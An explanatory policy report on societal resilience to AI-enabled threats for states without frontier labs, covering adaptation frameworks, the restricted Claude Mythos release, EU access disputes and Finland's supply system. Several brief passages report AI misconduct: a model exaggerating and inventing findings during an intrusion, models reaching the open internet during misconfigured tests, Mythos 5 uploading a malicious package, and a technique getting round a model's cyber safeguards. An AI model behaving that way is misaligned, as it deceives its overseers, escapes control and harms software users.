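# How states without frontier AI labs can build societal resilience to AI-enabled threats

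## The threats and what resilience means

Societal resilience is a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to a shock while its essential functions continue. Researchers have long used the idea to study disasters, climate and public health, but have only recently applied it to artificial intelligence. People can use AI systems to break into computers, work on biological weapons or deceive the public, and the damage they do depends on the society they attack as well as the system they use.

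That matters most to countries that do not build the tool. A frontier lab is a company that develops the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Most are in the United States or China. A middle power is a state with real diplomatic, economic or military weight that is not a superpower, though scholars of international relations have never agreed on exactly which states qualify. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) defines an AI middle power as one that hosts no frontier developer but has some leverage over how companies deploy their models, through its market, regional influence or regulators. The paper sets the frontier at 10²⁶ computing operations in training, a threshold taken from Californian law. France and Canada count as middle powers because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose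 models with less computing power than that. Small states such as Estonia also have no frontier developer, but they have less leverage.

Many of these governments write rules on AI, but the rules rarely bind the companies that build frontier models. In July 2026, only 22 percent of the provisions that Schwab and colleagues mapped were in binding law, and outside the European Union no jurisdiction in their sample legally required developers to evaluate their models. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Race Worth Winning* (2026) that middle powers do have working economies and bureaucracies. Those institutions also run the hospitals, power grids and elections that an attacker would target, and a government can change them without a frontier lab's permission.

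### How AI can assist an attack

In a cyberattack, the attacker studies a target, gets in, runs code there, and then steals, encrypts or disrupts something. AI can help with every step. It can write a convincing email that tricks an employee into revealing a password, search software for flaws, write programs that exploit them, and repeat the attempt against thousands of targets with little effort. The most valuable flaws are zero-days, which are unknown to anyone who could fix them, so no patch exists when an attacker first uses them. AI models now find flaws in critical software in large numbers. They give amateurs skills they lacked and help expert teams work faster. Defenders can search their own software in the same way, so much depends on who searches first and how fast the owners of vulnerable machines install the fix.

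A biological attack is the deliberate release of a pathogen or toxin. It takes knowledge, materials and laboratory skill, and the difficulty of combining them has kept it out of reach of most people who might want to try. AI could lower the knowledge barrier by explaining technical literature and helping a novice solve problems that would otherwise require a trained colleague. Several developers could not rule out this possibility when they tested their 2025 models. The attacker would still have to obtain biological material. One way is to order DNA from companies that make it, so those companies can screen orders and customers for signs of danger. Unlike most computer intrusions, an infectious agent keeps spreading after the attacker has stopped doing anything.

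Of these threats, deception takes the fewest resources to attempt. Generative AI produces text, voices, images and video that can impersonate a candidate, give voters the wrong polling date or imitate a company director who wants money transferred. It can also tailor a message to one recipient, which a person once had to do by hand. Once people believe that anyone can fake a recording, a politician can dismiss a genuine one as fake, an indirect effect that researchers call the liar's dividend. The amount of synthetic material in circulation is much easier to measure than the number of minds it changes, and one doesn't establish the other.

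### Acting outside the model

Most work on AI safety acts on the model itself. Developers train it to refuse dangerous requests, or they limit who may use it. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) proposes that societies also adapt, which means reducing the harm expected from a given AI capability at a given level of spread, without changing the AI system.

Bernardi and colleagues begin their argument with the limits of restriction. Training a model of any given ability keeps getting cheaper, so more people can do it. Users find ways around safeguards, or remove them from models they have downloaded. Restrictions can also hinder legitimate work, because a model that finds software flaws for a criminal will also find them for a security company. Events since 2024 have mostly strengthened this argument. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*,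 Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) put open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter, 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones. They also made societal resilience a separate research priority, arguing that growing misuse had shown prevention to be insufficient. Bernardi and colleagues still want governments to keep restrictions. They regard adaptation as an addition to those safeguards, and no more failsafe than they are.

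The framework follows a causal chain from capability to harm. Someone develops a system, the capability diffuses to more people, someone uses it harmfully, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has a wider impact. Restrictions on models target development and diffusion. Adaptation takes those two stages as given and intervenes later in the chain. Avoidance makes the harmful use less likely, defence prevents or reduces the initial harm, and remedy limits the damage that follows.

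In *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, an essay for general readers, Bernardi considers a hypothetical AI system that can largely automate spear phishing, which is email fraud written for one particular victim.

- Avoidance means passing laws against the fraud, enforcing them visibly and getting better at detecting it, so that fewer people try. (Punishment comes after the crime, but Bernardi and colleagues place it here because it works by putting off the next offender.)
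- Defence means better spam filters, and a public that knows such emails exist. The message goes out and nobody surrenders a password.
- Remedy means insurance or compensation. The thief has the victim's credentials, and the victim gets some or all of the money back.

The approach is attractive for a country without a lab because measures such as spam filters don't need a developer's permission. It has also worked before. Bernardi points to road deaths, which began to fall around 1970, even as the number of vehicles kept rising, as seatbelts, crumple zones, speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving took effect. The comparison is encouraging about the method but much less so about the timing. Cars had been spreading for decades before deaths began to fall, whereas by the Singapore Consensus estimate, societies have at most a year between a capability's appearance at the frontier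 and its arrival in a model that anyone can download.

So a society has to keep repeating the work. Bernardi and colleagues describe a cycle with three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks, which means tracing the particular path by which a given system could cause harm.
2. Identify possible responses and assess them, including what they cost and how far they obstruct harmless uses.
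3. Put the chosen responses in place and measure whether they work, which leads back to the start.

They define resilience as the capacity to carry out this cycle. Each step can fail. Societies took decades to act on smoking even after its consequences were widely understood. States without frontier labs may run into trouble earlier, at the assessment stage. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that most decision-makers, apart from the few with access to the most powerful models, lack the data, tools or networks to prepare for the next crisis. A government without access to these models can still install defences, but it may not know which ones it needs.

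### Resist, absorb, recover, adapt

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts resilience measures into four types. Resistance acts before a shock to make it less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going during the shock, recovery restores normal function afterwards, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. The report's examples include the following.

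| Threat | Resist | Absorb | Recover | Adapt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Multi-factor authentication; regular checks for weaknesses | Isolate infected systems while backup systems carry critical work | Rebuild from offline backups without paying a ransom | Report incidents; reward better security |
| Biological attack | Screen DNA orders and the customers behind them | Early detection, contact tracing, quarantine | Stockpiled vaccines, antibiotics and equipment | Stronger international biosecurity rules |
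| Deception | Media literacy; disclosure of synthetic content | Detect and label synthetic content in real time | Notify and correct those it reached | Legal liability for undisclosed synthetic content |

Bernardi and colleagues use "adaptation" for everything a society does outside the model, while the *International AI Safety Report* uses it only for the last of four functions. A hospital's backup generator is therefore a remedy in Bernardi and colleagues' scheme and absorption in the report's. The meaning of "resilience" is also unsettled. The *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) repeats a common definition, which it cautions is controversial, that covers only the ability of communities to cope with outside stress. Even within the *International AI Safety Report*, the chapter on resilience includes resistance but the glossary entry leaves it out. The choice of definition affects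 how much credit a country gets for its preparations. If resistance counts, a country that suffers few successful attacks looks resilient, even if the attackers simply went somewhere else.

Bengio and colleagues found little evidence on whether most of these measures work against AI-enabled harm, and the examples in their table come from precedents that didn't involve AI. They have better evidence on how failures spread from one system to another. After Hurricane Sandy hit New York in 2012, the airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights stayed late because road and rail delays kept airline staff from getting to work. An airport's own emergency plan cannot fix road and rail delays. Private firms also may not pay for protection that mostly benefits others, so someone else, usually the state, has to organise it.

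### Expected loss, and where it misleads

Arithmetic shows what preparation can achieve when the attacker's tools improve. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, build their estimates from the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Attackers multiplied by attempts per attacker gives total attempts, so in its simplest form:

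Expected loss = attempts × chance of success × loss per success

Every number in the next table is invented.

| Situation | Attempts a year | Chance of success | Loss per success | Successes a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 2% | €1 million | 2 | €2 million |
| With AI, no preparation | 1,000 | 2% | €1 million | 20 | €20 million |
| With AI and preparation | 800 | 0.5% | €0.4 million | 4 | €1.6 million |

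AI multiplies the number of attempted attacks by ten, and the expected loss rises tenfold. The country then deters a fifth of the attempts (avoidance), stops three-quarters of the remaining attacks that would have succeeded (defence), and cuts the cost of each successful attack by 60 percent (remedy). Deterrence alone would leave an expected loss of €16 million, reducing the cost of each attack €8 million, and better defence €5 million, all above the starting level. Together, the three measures bring the loss below that level, with the AI system unchanged. Yet the country now suffers four successful attacks a year, up from two before, so counting incidents would wrongly suggest that its resilience had got worse.

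The example is optimistic in assuming that AI raises only the number of attempts. Murray and colleagues modelled nine kinds of attack and found that AI contributed through all four of their factors and that no single factor dominated, though they advise against using their exact figures for decisions. If AI also doubled the chance of success to 4 percent, the unprepared loss would be €40 million. The same proportional cuts would reduce that to €3.2 million, which is more than the loss before AI arrived.

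Expected loss is a useful measure for harms that come often and in similar sizes, but it misleads badly where one successful attack could be catastrophic. Suppose one threat costs a country €2 million every year, and another has a one in 10,000 chance each year of costing €20 billion. Both have an expected loss of €2 million a year, but a ministry that sets aside that sum each year would cover the first threat's losses and almost none of the €20 billion.

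Pandemics are harder still, because nobody knows their average death toll. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied deaths from epidemics over some 2,500 years and found an extremely fat tail. For large *x*, the chance that an epidemic kills more than *x* people falls roughly as 1/*x*^α, and they estimated that α was below 1. If α were exactly 1, a toll ten times as large would be a tenth as likely, so each tenfold range of tolls would add the same amount to the average. With no upper limit on deaths, the average would be infinite. If α is below 1, each range adds more than the last. The size of the human population keeps the true average finite, but the average of past epidemics is a poor guide to it.

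The shape of that curve is disputed. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) reanalyzed the same 72 epidemics and found the data compatible with the curve but inconclusive, since a distribution with a thinner tail and a finite average fits equally well. The dispute matters less for planning than it might seem, because under either curve a planner who goes by the typical result will prepare for the wrong event. Using the thinner tail, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020) calculates that epidemics that pass one million deaths kill about 109 million people on average. Most of the simulated averages are far lower, close to the historical record, but a few enormous outbreaks raise the overall figure.

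Governments that rank risks by likelihood and impact face this problem. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that Britain's National Security Risk Assessment leaves out emerging risks more than two years away, as well as those with a likelihood below once in 100,000 years. Even a correct ranking doesn't guarantee adequate plans. Pandemic influenza topped the British register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans still missed the symptomless transmission of COVID-19. The paper recommends that governments ask what the state must be able to do across many different scenarios, then favour capabilities that help in most of them, plus low-cost protection against the worst. In its pilot, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule tested. The paper treats this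 ranking as tentative, since it covers only 13 of 65 capabilities, each rated at most twice.

### Total defence

Some countries have practised that kind of mobilisation for decades to prepare for military attack. Total defence is planning that joins military defence with civil authorities, companies and citizens. It grew out of the world wars, when whole populations became targets and factories and morale mattered as much as the front line. According to Pursiainen (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Contemporary Total Defence*, it took hold during the Cold War mainly in small or non-aligned European states, among them Finland, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland and Yugoslavia. The non-aligned states had to rely largely on themselves. They could not defeat a superpower, but they could inflict serious losses on an invader through conscription, local forces and a population ready to resist. The civil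 side, including shelters, supplies and public morale, was meant to keep the country running while it fought.

After 1990 the threat receded, and most of these systems shrank or turned into civil protection against accidents and natural disasters. Russia's interventions in Ukraine in 2014 and 2022 reversed the trend. The list of things to protect had also grown well beyond territory. In 2016 NATO set its members seven baseline requirements for civil preparedness, covering continuity of government, energy, food and water, communications, transport, mass casualties and uncontrolled movements of people. The Swedish Armed Forces' *The Strategic Environment and Planning Assumptions for Swedish Total Defence* (2026) covers cyberattacks and sabotage alongside conventional military attack.

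An organisation that can keep water running under bombardment would also be useful during a cyberattack on the water company. But total defence assumes a hostile state and a population that will rally against it, whereas an AI-assisted attack may come from a criminal group that nobody can identify. Total defence also depends on social cohesion. Yugoslavia trained its whole society for war and spread weapons across its republics, and this preparation contributed to the fighting when the federation broke up.

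National versions differ enough that Pursiainen sorts them into types. Finland is a "sustainer" that never dismantled its Cold War system and now calls it comprehensive security. Sweden dismantled its system and has been rebuilding it. Estonia counts as a latecomer, since it emphasised NATO's collective defence after joining the alliance. Singapore, a city-state in Southeast Asia, is the outlier. It launched Total Defence in 1984, inspired by Sweden and Switzerland, with military, civil, economic, social and psychological pillars, and added a digital pillar in 2019.

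## The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview: options for states without access

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it did not plan to release to the public. The model's programming skill made it better than all but the best human experts at finding software flaws and writing programs to exploit them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within a few weeks the model had found thousands of zero-days (previously unknown flaws), mostly without human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in an operating system known for its security, had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

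Anthropic expected other developers to catch up soon, so it tried to give defenders a head start. Under Project Glasswing it shared the model with eleven American partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and with more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also offered up to $100 million in usage credits. The US government and a British testing body also got access, but most other governments did not. Chatham House reported concern that those governments could come to depend on American companies for their cybersecurity.

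### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results the same month in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a set of short, separate hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview succeeded 73 percent of the time at the hardest level, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full takeover takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a person. Mythos Preview finished all the steps in three of ten attempts and completed 22 on average, against 16 for the next best model. It failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. By May a newer version had completed both simulations, finishing the company network in six of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

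Real networks are harder to attack than the simulated ones, which had no security staff or defensive software. The model also faced no penalty for actions that would normally set off an alarm. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in, but could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended one.

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the independent research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence on whether the model was a leap or good marketing, and reaches a different conclusion for each of its two skills. Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test exploit writing, and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the existing trend, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released the same month, was about three months ahead.

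The evidence on finding flaws is less clear. In May, 21 large organisations recorded 262 percent more serious vulnerabilities than in a typical period of 2025. But Glasswing had just paid for a very large search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. The maintainers of curl, heavily audited software that several AI scanners had already checked, got one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

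For a country outside Glasswing this is mixed news. Defenders mainly need to find flaws, and models that anyone could buy were already good at that. Attackers also need working exploits, which is where Mythos Preview pulled ahead. (Defenders do get something from exploits, since a working one proves that a flaw is real and saves staff from chasing false alarms.)

### Who got access after April

OpenAI followed a month later with a limited preview of a specialised cyber model, announced in *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). It offered access to the European Commission and to defenders whose identity it had verified. Anthropic, meanwhile, declined to appear at a European Parliament hearing, citing short notice, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026)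 described a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) relayed a report that ENISA and NATO were among those added. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* reported that it was still unclear how far Anthropic could see into EU systems when European bodies used the model.

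On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using two models it had just launched. The order applied even to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 was for vetted partners, and Fable 5 was a public version with safeguards that block dangerous cyber work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for all customers, which it did that day. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way around Fable's safeguards, and argued that the technique had exposed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The government later lifted the controls, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of American organisations.

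ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, five months after the first announcement. It had received OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release. During the wait for Mythos 5, 30 members of the European Parliament wrote to the Commission demanding access, and on 2 August the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act's rules on the most capable models. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether the pressure worked. The American order also came during this period, so Anthropic's reluctance can't explain all of the delay. ENISA still did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

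By December 2026, access was much wider. Security teams can apply for one of three tiers of access, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists the newest model at $8 per million input tokens (short pieces of text), where Mythos Preview cost $25. The public can use Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with safeguards. With its safeguards off, Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5 scored 67.6 percent on a test of complete cyber operations. Mythos Preview scored 29.2 percent on a test of the same name in the spring, though the tasks may have changed since. Products on general sale now have the capability that Anthropic withheld in April, and safeguards keep most customers from using it.

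Open-weight models have no such barrier. The Singapore Consensus estimates that they lag closed models by 3 to 12 months, which would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between July 2026 and April 2027. The gap may already have been small for finding flaws. Epoch cites a claim by the security startup AISLE that even some small open models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased.

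### What attackers have done with AI

In the best-known case, which predates Mythos, Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions in each operation. Several security researchers doubted this, partly because the company published no technical evidence that others could check. Anthropic itself reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, so the operators had to verify its results. The two sides were partly measuring different things, since a person who does a tenth of the work may still make most of the important decisions, such as which targets to attack and when to go further.

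By June 2026 Google had reported that a criminal group had also used AI to find a software flaw, according to Chatham House. *NATO cyberdefense spending rises tenfold as AI threats grow, official says* (DiMolfetta and Konkel, 2026) reported in December that Canadian and American officials were confronting intrusions that involved AI. Other intrusions happened without anyone ordering them. Anthropic disclosed in September that models had reached the open internet during badly configured tests, and that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. These cases show that AI can take part in real break-ins, but not how often it does, and victims often can't tell whether an attacker used AI.

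Time to exploit, the time between a flaw becoming public and its first known use in an attack, comes closer to a measurement. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, put the average at 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 32 days in 2021 and 2022, and five days in 2023. AI can't explain much of this fall, because the AI Security Institute found that as late as 2024 the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. InternetUA's *НАТО залучає OpenAI та Microsoft на тлі кіберзагроз* (2026) reports that Jean-Charles Ellermann-Kingombe, a senior NATO official, now warns that AI could cut the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use from years to hours or even minutes.

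Even the older figures change what a defender has to do. A hospital that needs 20 days to test and install a patch finishes 12 days before an attacker who needs 32 days to exploit the flaw, but is exposed for 15 days to an attacker who needs five. If the attacker needs an hour, the hospital will be exposed almost every time and has to cope by isolating the vulnerable machine or carrying on without it.

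### Four responses

A state could build its own frontier model so that it never loses access. The order of 12 June is the best argument for doing so. A government that holds a trained model on its own computers can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Few middle powers could pay for this alone, but several could share the cost, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with American aircraft makers. In a paper on sovereign AI, Chatham House describes growing interest in such a project and names Mistral and Cohere as companies that might combine national backing with cross-border work.

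*What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) objects that states that build their own models still depend on foreign hardware. South Korea has committed $75 billion to sovereign AI, and its models run on American-designed Nvidia chips. India's national programme has installed more than 38,000 AI processors, all of them foreign. The objection is right about the hardware, but losing chip supplies is a different risk from losing access to a model. If a supplier stops exporting chips, a country can't expand its computing capacity, but the chips it already has keep working. The June order switched off a model within hours. Time is a bigger problem for states that want to build their own. Even if they agreed today to build a shared model, it wouldn't be ready in time to help with the flaws that attackers can find this winter.

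Aligning with a superpower can get a state access faster. Chatham House expects the next advance of this size to come from the United States or China, so a close relationship with one of them may be the only way to see it early. The United Arab Emirates used its capital and energy to negotiate access to advanced American models and a place in American data-centre plans. Britain, a close US ally with a respected testing institute, published its evaluation of Mythos Preview five months before ENISA's access to Mythos 5 was confirmed. Aligning with a superpower also spares a small state from duplicating work that someone else does better.

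The weakness of this option is that the partner can withdraw access. The June order applied to every foreign national, with no exception for allies, and when access resumed, Anthropic's announcement concerned American organisations. Chatham House advises states that choose this path to put the terms in writing, including the conditions under which a partner may suspend access, and to keep enough expertise at home to leave the arrangement. Buying from several suppliers helps against a decision by one company, but much less against a decision by the US government if all the suppliers are American.

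Middle powers have more bargaining power when they coordinate, because AI companies want customers across a whole bloc and want to avoid a disaster that brings down shared systems. National AI institutes could use their existing cooperation to share warnings and support joint response teams. Chatham House adds that Switzerland, Singapore or Britain could host emergency channels in case talks between Washington and Beijing stall. States can do some of this without an AI company, as the Nordic and Baltic countries did when they shared warnings in autumn 2026.

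Large groups of states can fund cyberdefence together. NATO's annual spending on it has risen tenfold, from tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, and in November OpenAI announced that it would work with the alliance on finding flaws and responding to incidents. That year's main cyber exercise brought together about 1,300 people from 29 allied and partner countries. However, nobody has yet published evidence of how many attacks this spending prevents. The EU's five-month wait for Mythos also shows that even a market of some 450 million people can't make a foreign company grant access quickly.

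A state's remaining option is to strengthen its own society's defences. After testing Mythos Preview, the AI Security Institute recommended regular updates, strict control over who can log in, secure settings and thorough logging. These established measures work against attackers whether or not they use AI. A country can also decide in advance which functions it must never lose, as Estonia's doctrine does, or give its agencies specific AI tasks, as Sweden did in 2026. The strongest argument for this option is that it doesn't depend on correctly predicting which company will lead next year or which governments will fall out with each other.

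### Do defenders need the best model?

The obvious objection is that good security habits can't stop an attack through a zero-day. An attacker with a model that finds such flaws will keep getting past defenders who have only a checklist, and those defenders will just get better at recovering. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks. This supports the objection, because finding them required someone to search with a frontier model. On this view, resilience is a second-best option for countries that have failed to get that capability.

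One reply comes from the debate about economic growth. WiredGov's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* (2026) argues that for most purposes, a widely used model near the frontier is worth more than a slightly better one that few people use. The article makes an exception for some military uses, where tiny advantages in speed decide the outcome. Cybersecurity might look like another exception, because an attacker needs only one flaw that the defender missed.

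But searching for flaws benefits many more people than those who do the searching. When Microsoft or the Linux developers fix a flaw, every hospital and ministry that runs the software can get the fix, including those in countries that never had access to the model, though they still have to install it. Anthropic says the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and patching flaws, since models find them faster than people can deal with them. A state that gained access to Mythos but changed nothing else would mostly have more flaws waiting to be fixed.

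Defenders can also use a frontier model without being able to give it instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a warning or a suggested patch. The company considers this much safer than direct access, because a customer can't steer the model towards an attack. These products may also be more useful than direct access for a small country with few specialists.

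This reply doesn't cover software that no large vendor maintains, such as a national population register, a benefits system from the 1990s or the control program at a local waterworks. The owners have to search the code for flaws themselves, which takes a capable model and people who know how to act on the results. They don't need to own a frontier model, but they do need some access to one, and the events of June show that a state should plan for losing it. Resilience and capability are poor substitutes for each other, because capability reduces the number of undiscovered flaws while resilience limits the damage from those that remain.

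### The EU's action plan

The EU has tried to pursue several of these responses at once. On 7 July 2026 the European Commission presented its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which criticises developers for often not explaining who gets access to their cyber models or why. A memorandum by Sweden's defence ministry (Försvarsdepartementet), *Meddelande om handlingsplan för cybersäkerhet och artificiell intelligens* (2026), sorts the plan's nine key actions into three groups.

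| Group | Key action | Who carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and safe use | 1. Build a European capacity to evaluate AI models, including their cyber skills (2027) | Commission |
| | 2. Write a blueprint for giving European organisations access to advanced models (end of 2026) | Commission, ENISA |
| | 3. Develop a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity work (end of 2026) | ENISA, the Commission's research centre |
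| Preparedness and faster repair | 4. Publish guidance on AI-driven threats and on the safe use of AI in defence | ENISA |
| | 5. Review how to find, rank and fix flaws faster | Commission, member states, ENISA, industry |
| | 6. Run a pilot project to secure important open-source software, partly with AI | ENISA with member states, EU institutions, industry and developers |
| European capacity | 7. Launch a "Grand Challenge" to expand European AI security tools (end of 2026) | Commission, the EU's cybersecurity competence centre, ENISA |
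| | 8. Let member states use the EU's AI factories, which offer computing power and expertise, for cybersecurity | Member states |
| | 9. Develop training in AI for cybersecurity staff (from the end of 2026) | Commission, member states, industry |

The blueprint deals most directly with what went wrong over Mythos. It is meant to set out which kinds of organisation should qualify for access, how to identify them and what security they must have. It should also cover how the EU will respond if a company or a foreign government withdraws a model, as happened less than four weeks before the plan appeared. The Commission will also look into buying access jointly with member states. But the blueprint is only guidance and creates no new duties for developers, so a company can still keep a European hospital waiting for access.

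The testing platform has a similar limit. Participants will bring their own access to the models and pay their own costs, so the platform will help only organisations that already have access to a model to find out what it can do. Action 5 gets less attention than either, but it directly addresses the patching bottleneck and would be useful even if every American developer cut Europe off.

Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen told the European Parliament that work on seven of the nine actions would begin in the autumn, according to the European Outdoor Group, a trade association. Members broadly agreed that Europe depends too much on foreign AI but disagreed about whether regulation or a lack of investment was more to blame. The plan is not binding law and has no immediate effect on national budgets.

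Sweden welcomed it but opposes any arrangement that would mainly centralise access to models in ENISA. Its government wants the agency to support and coordinate model testing, and warned that new EU structures must not draw staff and money away from national operations. A single European buyer would bargain better with a frontier lab, but staff in Sweden would still have to repair the computers of, for example, a Swedish water company.

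## Finland: stockpiles, company agreements and continuity planning

The staff who repair a water company's computers after an attack also need electricity, fuel, working phones and a way to pay for food. Finland plans for all of these together under comprehensive security, a model in which authorities, companies, organisations and citizens jointly protect society's vital functions. The model long predates concern about AI, and the agency that runs the stockpiles has its roots in a National Board of Economic Defence of the 1950s.

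The Finnish Government's *Security Strategy for Society* (2025) is the latest version of a document that dates from 2003. It names seven vital functions and divides the work of protecting them into 56 tasks, each with a ministry in charge. Where several ministries share a task, the first named coordinates the work and reports on it. The table gives one task for each function.

| Vital function | Example of a task | Ministry in charge |
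|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Keep the country's leaders informed during a crisis | Prime Minister's Office |
| International and EU activities | Keep foreign trade going | Foreign Affairs |
| Defence capability | Military defence | Defence |
| Internal security | Hold elections | Justice |
| Economy, infrastructure and security of supply | Keep energy flowing | Economic Affairs and Employment |
| Functional capacity of the population and services | Provide health and social care | Social Affairs and Health |
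| Psychological resilience | Keep youth work and sport running | Education and Culture |

The strategy explains how the existing duties of ministries, municipalities and companies fit together. Those duties come from the Emergency Powers Act, the laws of each sector and contracts, and the strategy adds no new ones. Its main rule is that whoever runs a service in normal times also runs it in a crisis, with everyone else in support, so nobody has to learn a new chain of command during an emergency. The rule is harder to apply when an attack affects several sectors, because several authorities are then each in charge of part of the response. The Prime Minister's Office coordinates the government's response, and its Situation Centre collects reports from the ministries around the clock.

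Much of the planning happens below the national level. Municipalities write contingency plans for their own services, such as daycare. Wellbeing services counties, the regional bodies that run health care, social care and rescue services, write plans that include arrangements with companies and associations. Regional forums share information and coordinate the plans. Associations organise volunteers, including people who turn up to help without belonging to any organisation. Companies have the largest role because they own most of the critical infrastructure.

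### The supply agency and its money

Security of supply means keeping essential goods and services available in a crisis. The National Emergency Supply Agency, which has just over 100 employees, manages stockpiles, pays for backup systems and organises cooperation with companies. A law that took effect on 1 April 2026 turned it from a public body into a government agency and changed its funding (National Emergency Supply Agency, *New law supports the strengthening and financial base of security of supply*, 2026).

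Most of the money comes from a small fee on energy, which the state collected mainly on fossil fuels until 2026. The National Audit Office of Finland's *Funding base for security of supply* (2025) found that revenue from the fee, adjusted for inflation, had almost halved since the early 2000s and no longer covered the cost of storage. In 2025 the fee raised €36.4 million while stockpiling cost €40 million, according to the National Emergency Supply Agency's *Annual Review and Sustainability Report 2025*. The state now collects a higher fee, mainly on electricity. The agency's *Funding* page estimates that it will raise €66 million in 2026 and €92 million in 2027, with about €25 million more a year from the national budget for running costs. The fee goes into a fund worth about €2 billion, but most of that is goods in storage, which the agency can't spend. The fund can borrow up to €600 million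 with the government's permission.

The National Audit Office of Finland also made criticisms that more revenue does not resolve. The government's 2024 decision on security of supply sets priorities but does not give their costs or specify which to drop if money runs short. Some agencies budgeted nothing for critical functions, so the fund paid for them, including salaries at the National Cyber Security Centre. The auditors also found that nobody knows how much preparedness adds to companies' spending. A government that wanted to copy the Finnish system would therefore struggle to estimate its cost.

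### What Finland stockpiles

The Nordic Labour Journal's *Finnish preparedness* reports that Finland holds nine months' worth of grain and five months' worth of oil products. Private owners hold most of the warehouses, and the state does not disclose their locations. The law also requires fuel importers to keep their own stocks, and a similar duty applies to some medicines. Emergency stockpiling cost €4.53 per resident in 2025, excluding capital costs.

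A stockpile gives a country time. If a cyberattack closes a port for three weeks, mills can keep grinding stored grain while engineers restore the port's systems, whether or not the attacker used AI. The agency drew on its stocks during COVID-19 in 2020. But the mills, lorries, shops and tills that get grain to households all run on software, and they can't be stockpiled.

### Pools of companies

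Finland relies on agreements with companies. The National Emergency Supply Agency groups critical companies by industry into "pools". In September 2025 there were 27 pools with about 1,500 companies, according to a presentation by the agency (2025). The energy sector has separate pools for electricity, gas, heat and liquid fuel, while banks and insurers belong to pools in the financial sector. Companies that normally compete meet in these pools to share information, plan and hold exercises, and the agency pays for 35 experts to keep the work going. At the level above the pools, each sector assesses how well prepared its industry is.

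The network offers more support as conditions worsen. In ordinary times, members get training, guides and exercises. In a disruption, they can also use a shared information platform and a cyber threat warning system. In a severe crisis, the agency can release stocks and support production. Participation is largely voluntary, although the law sets continuity requirements in many sectors. In 2026, the agency began setting up a Digital Society sector with four new pools, after a review found that it needed to examine more closely how industries depend on one another.

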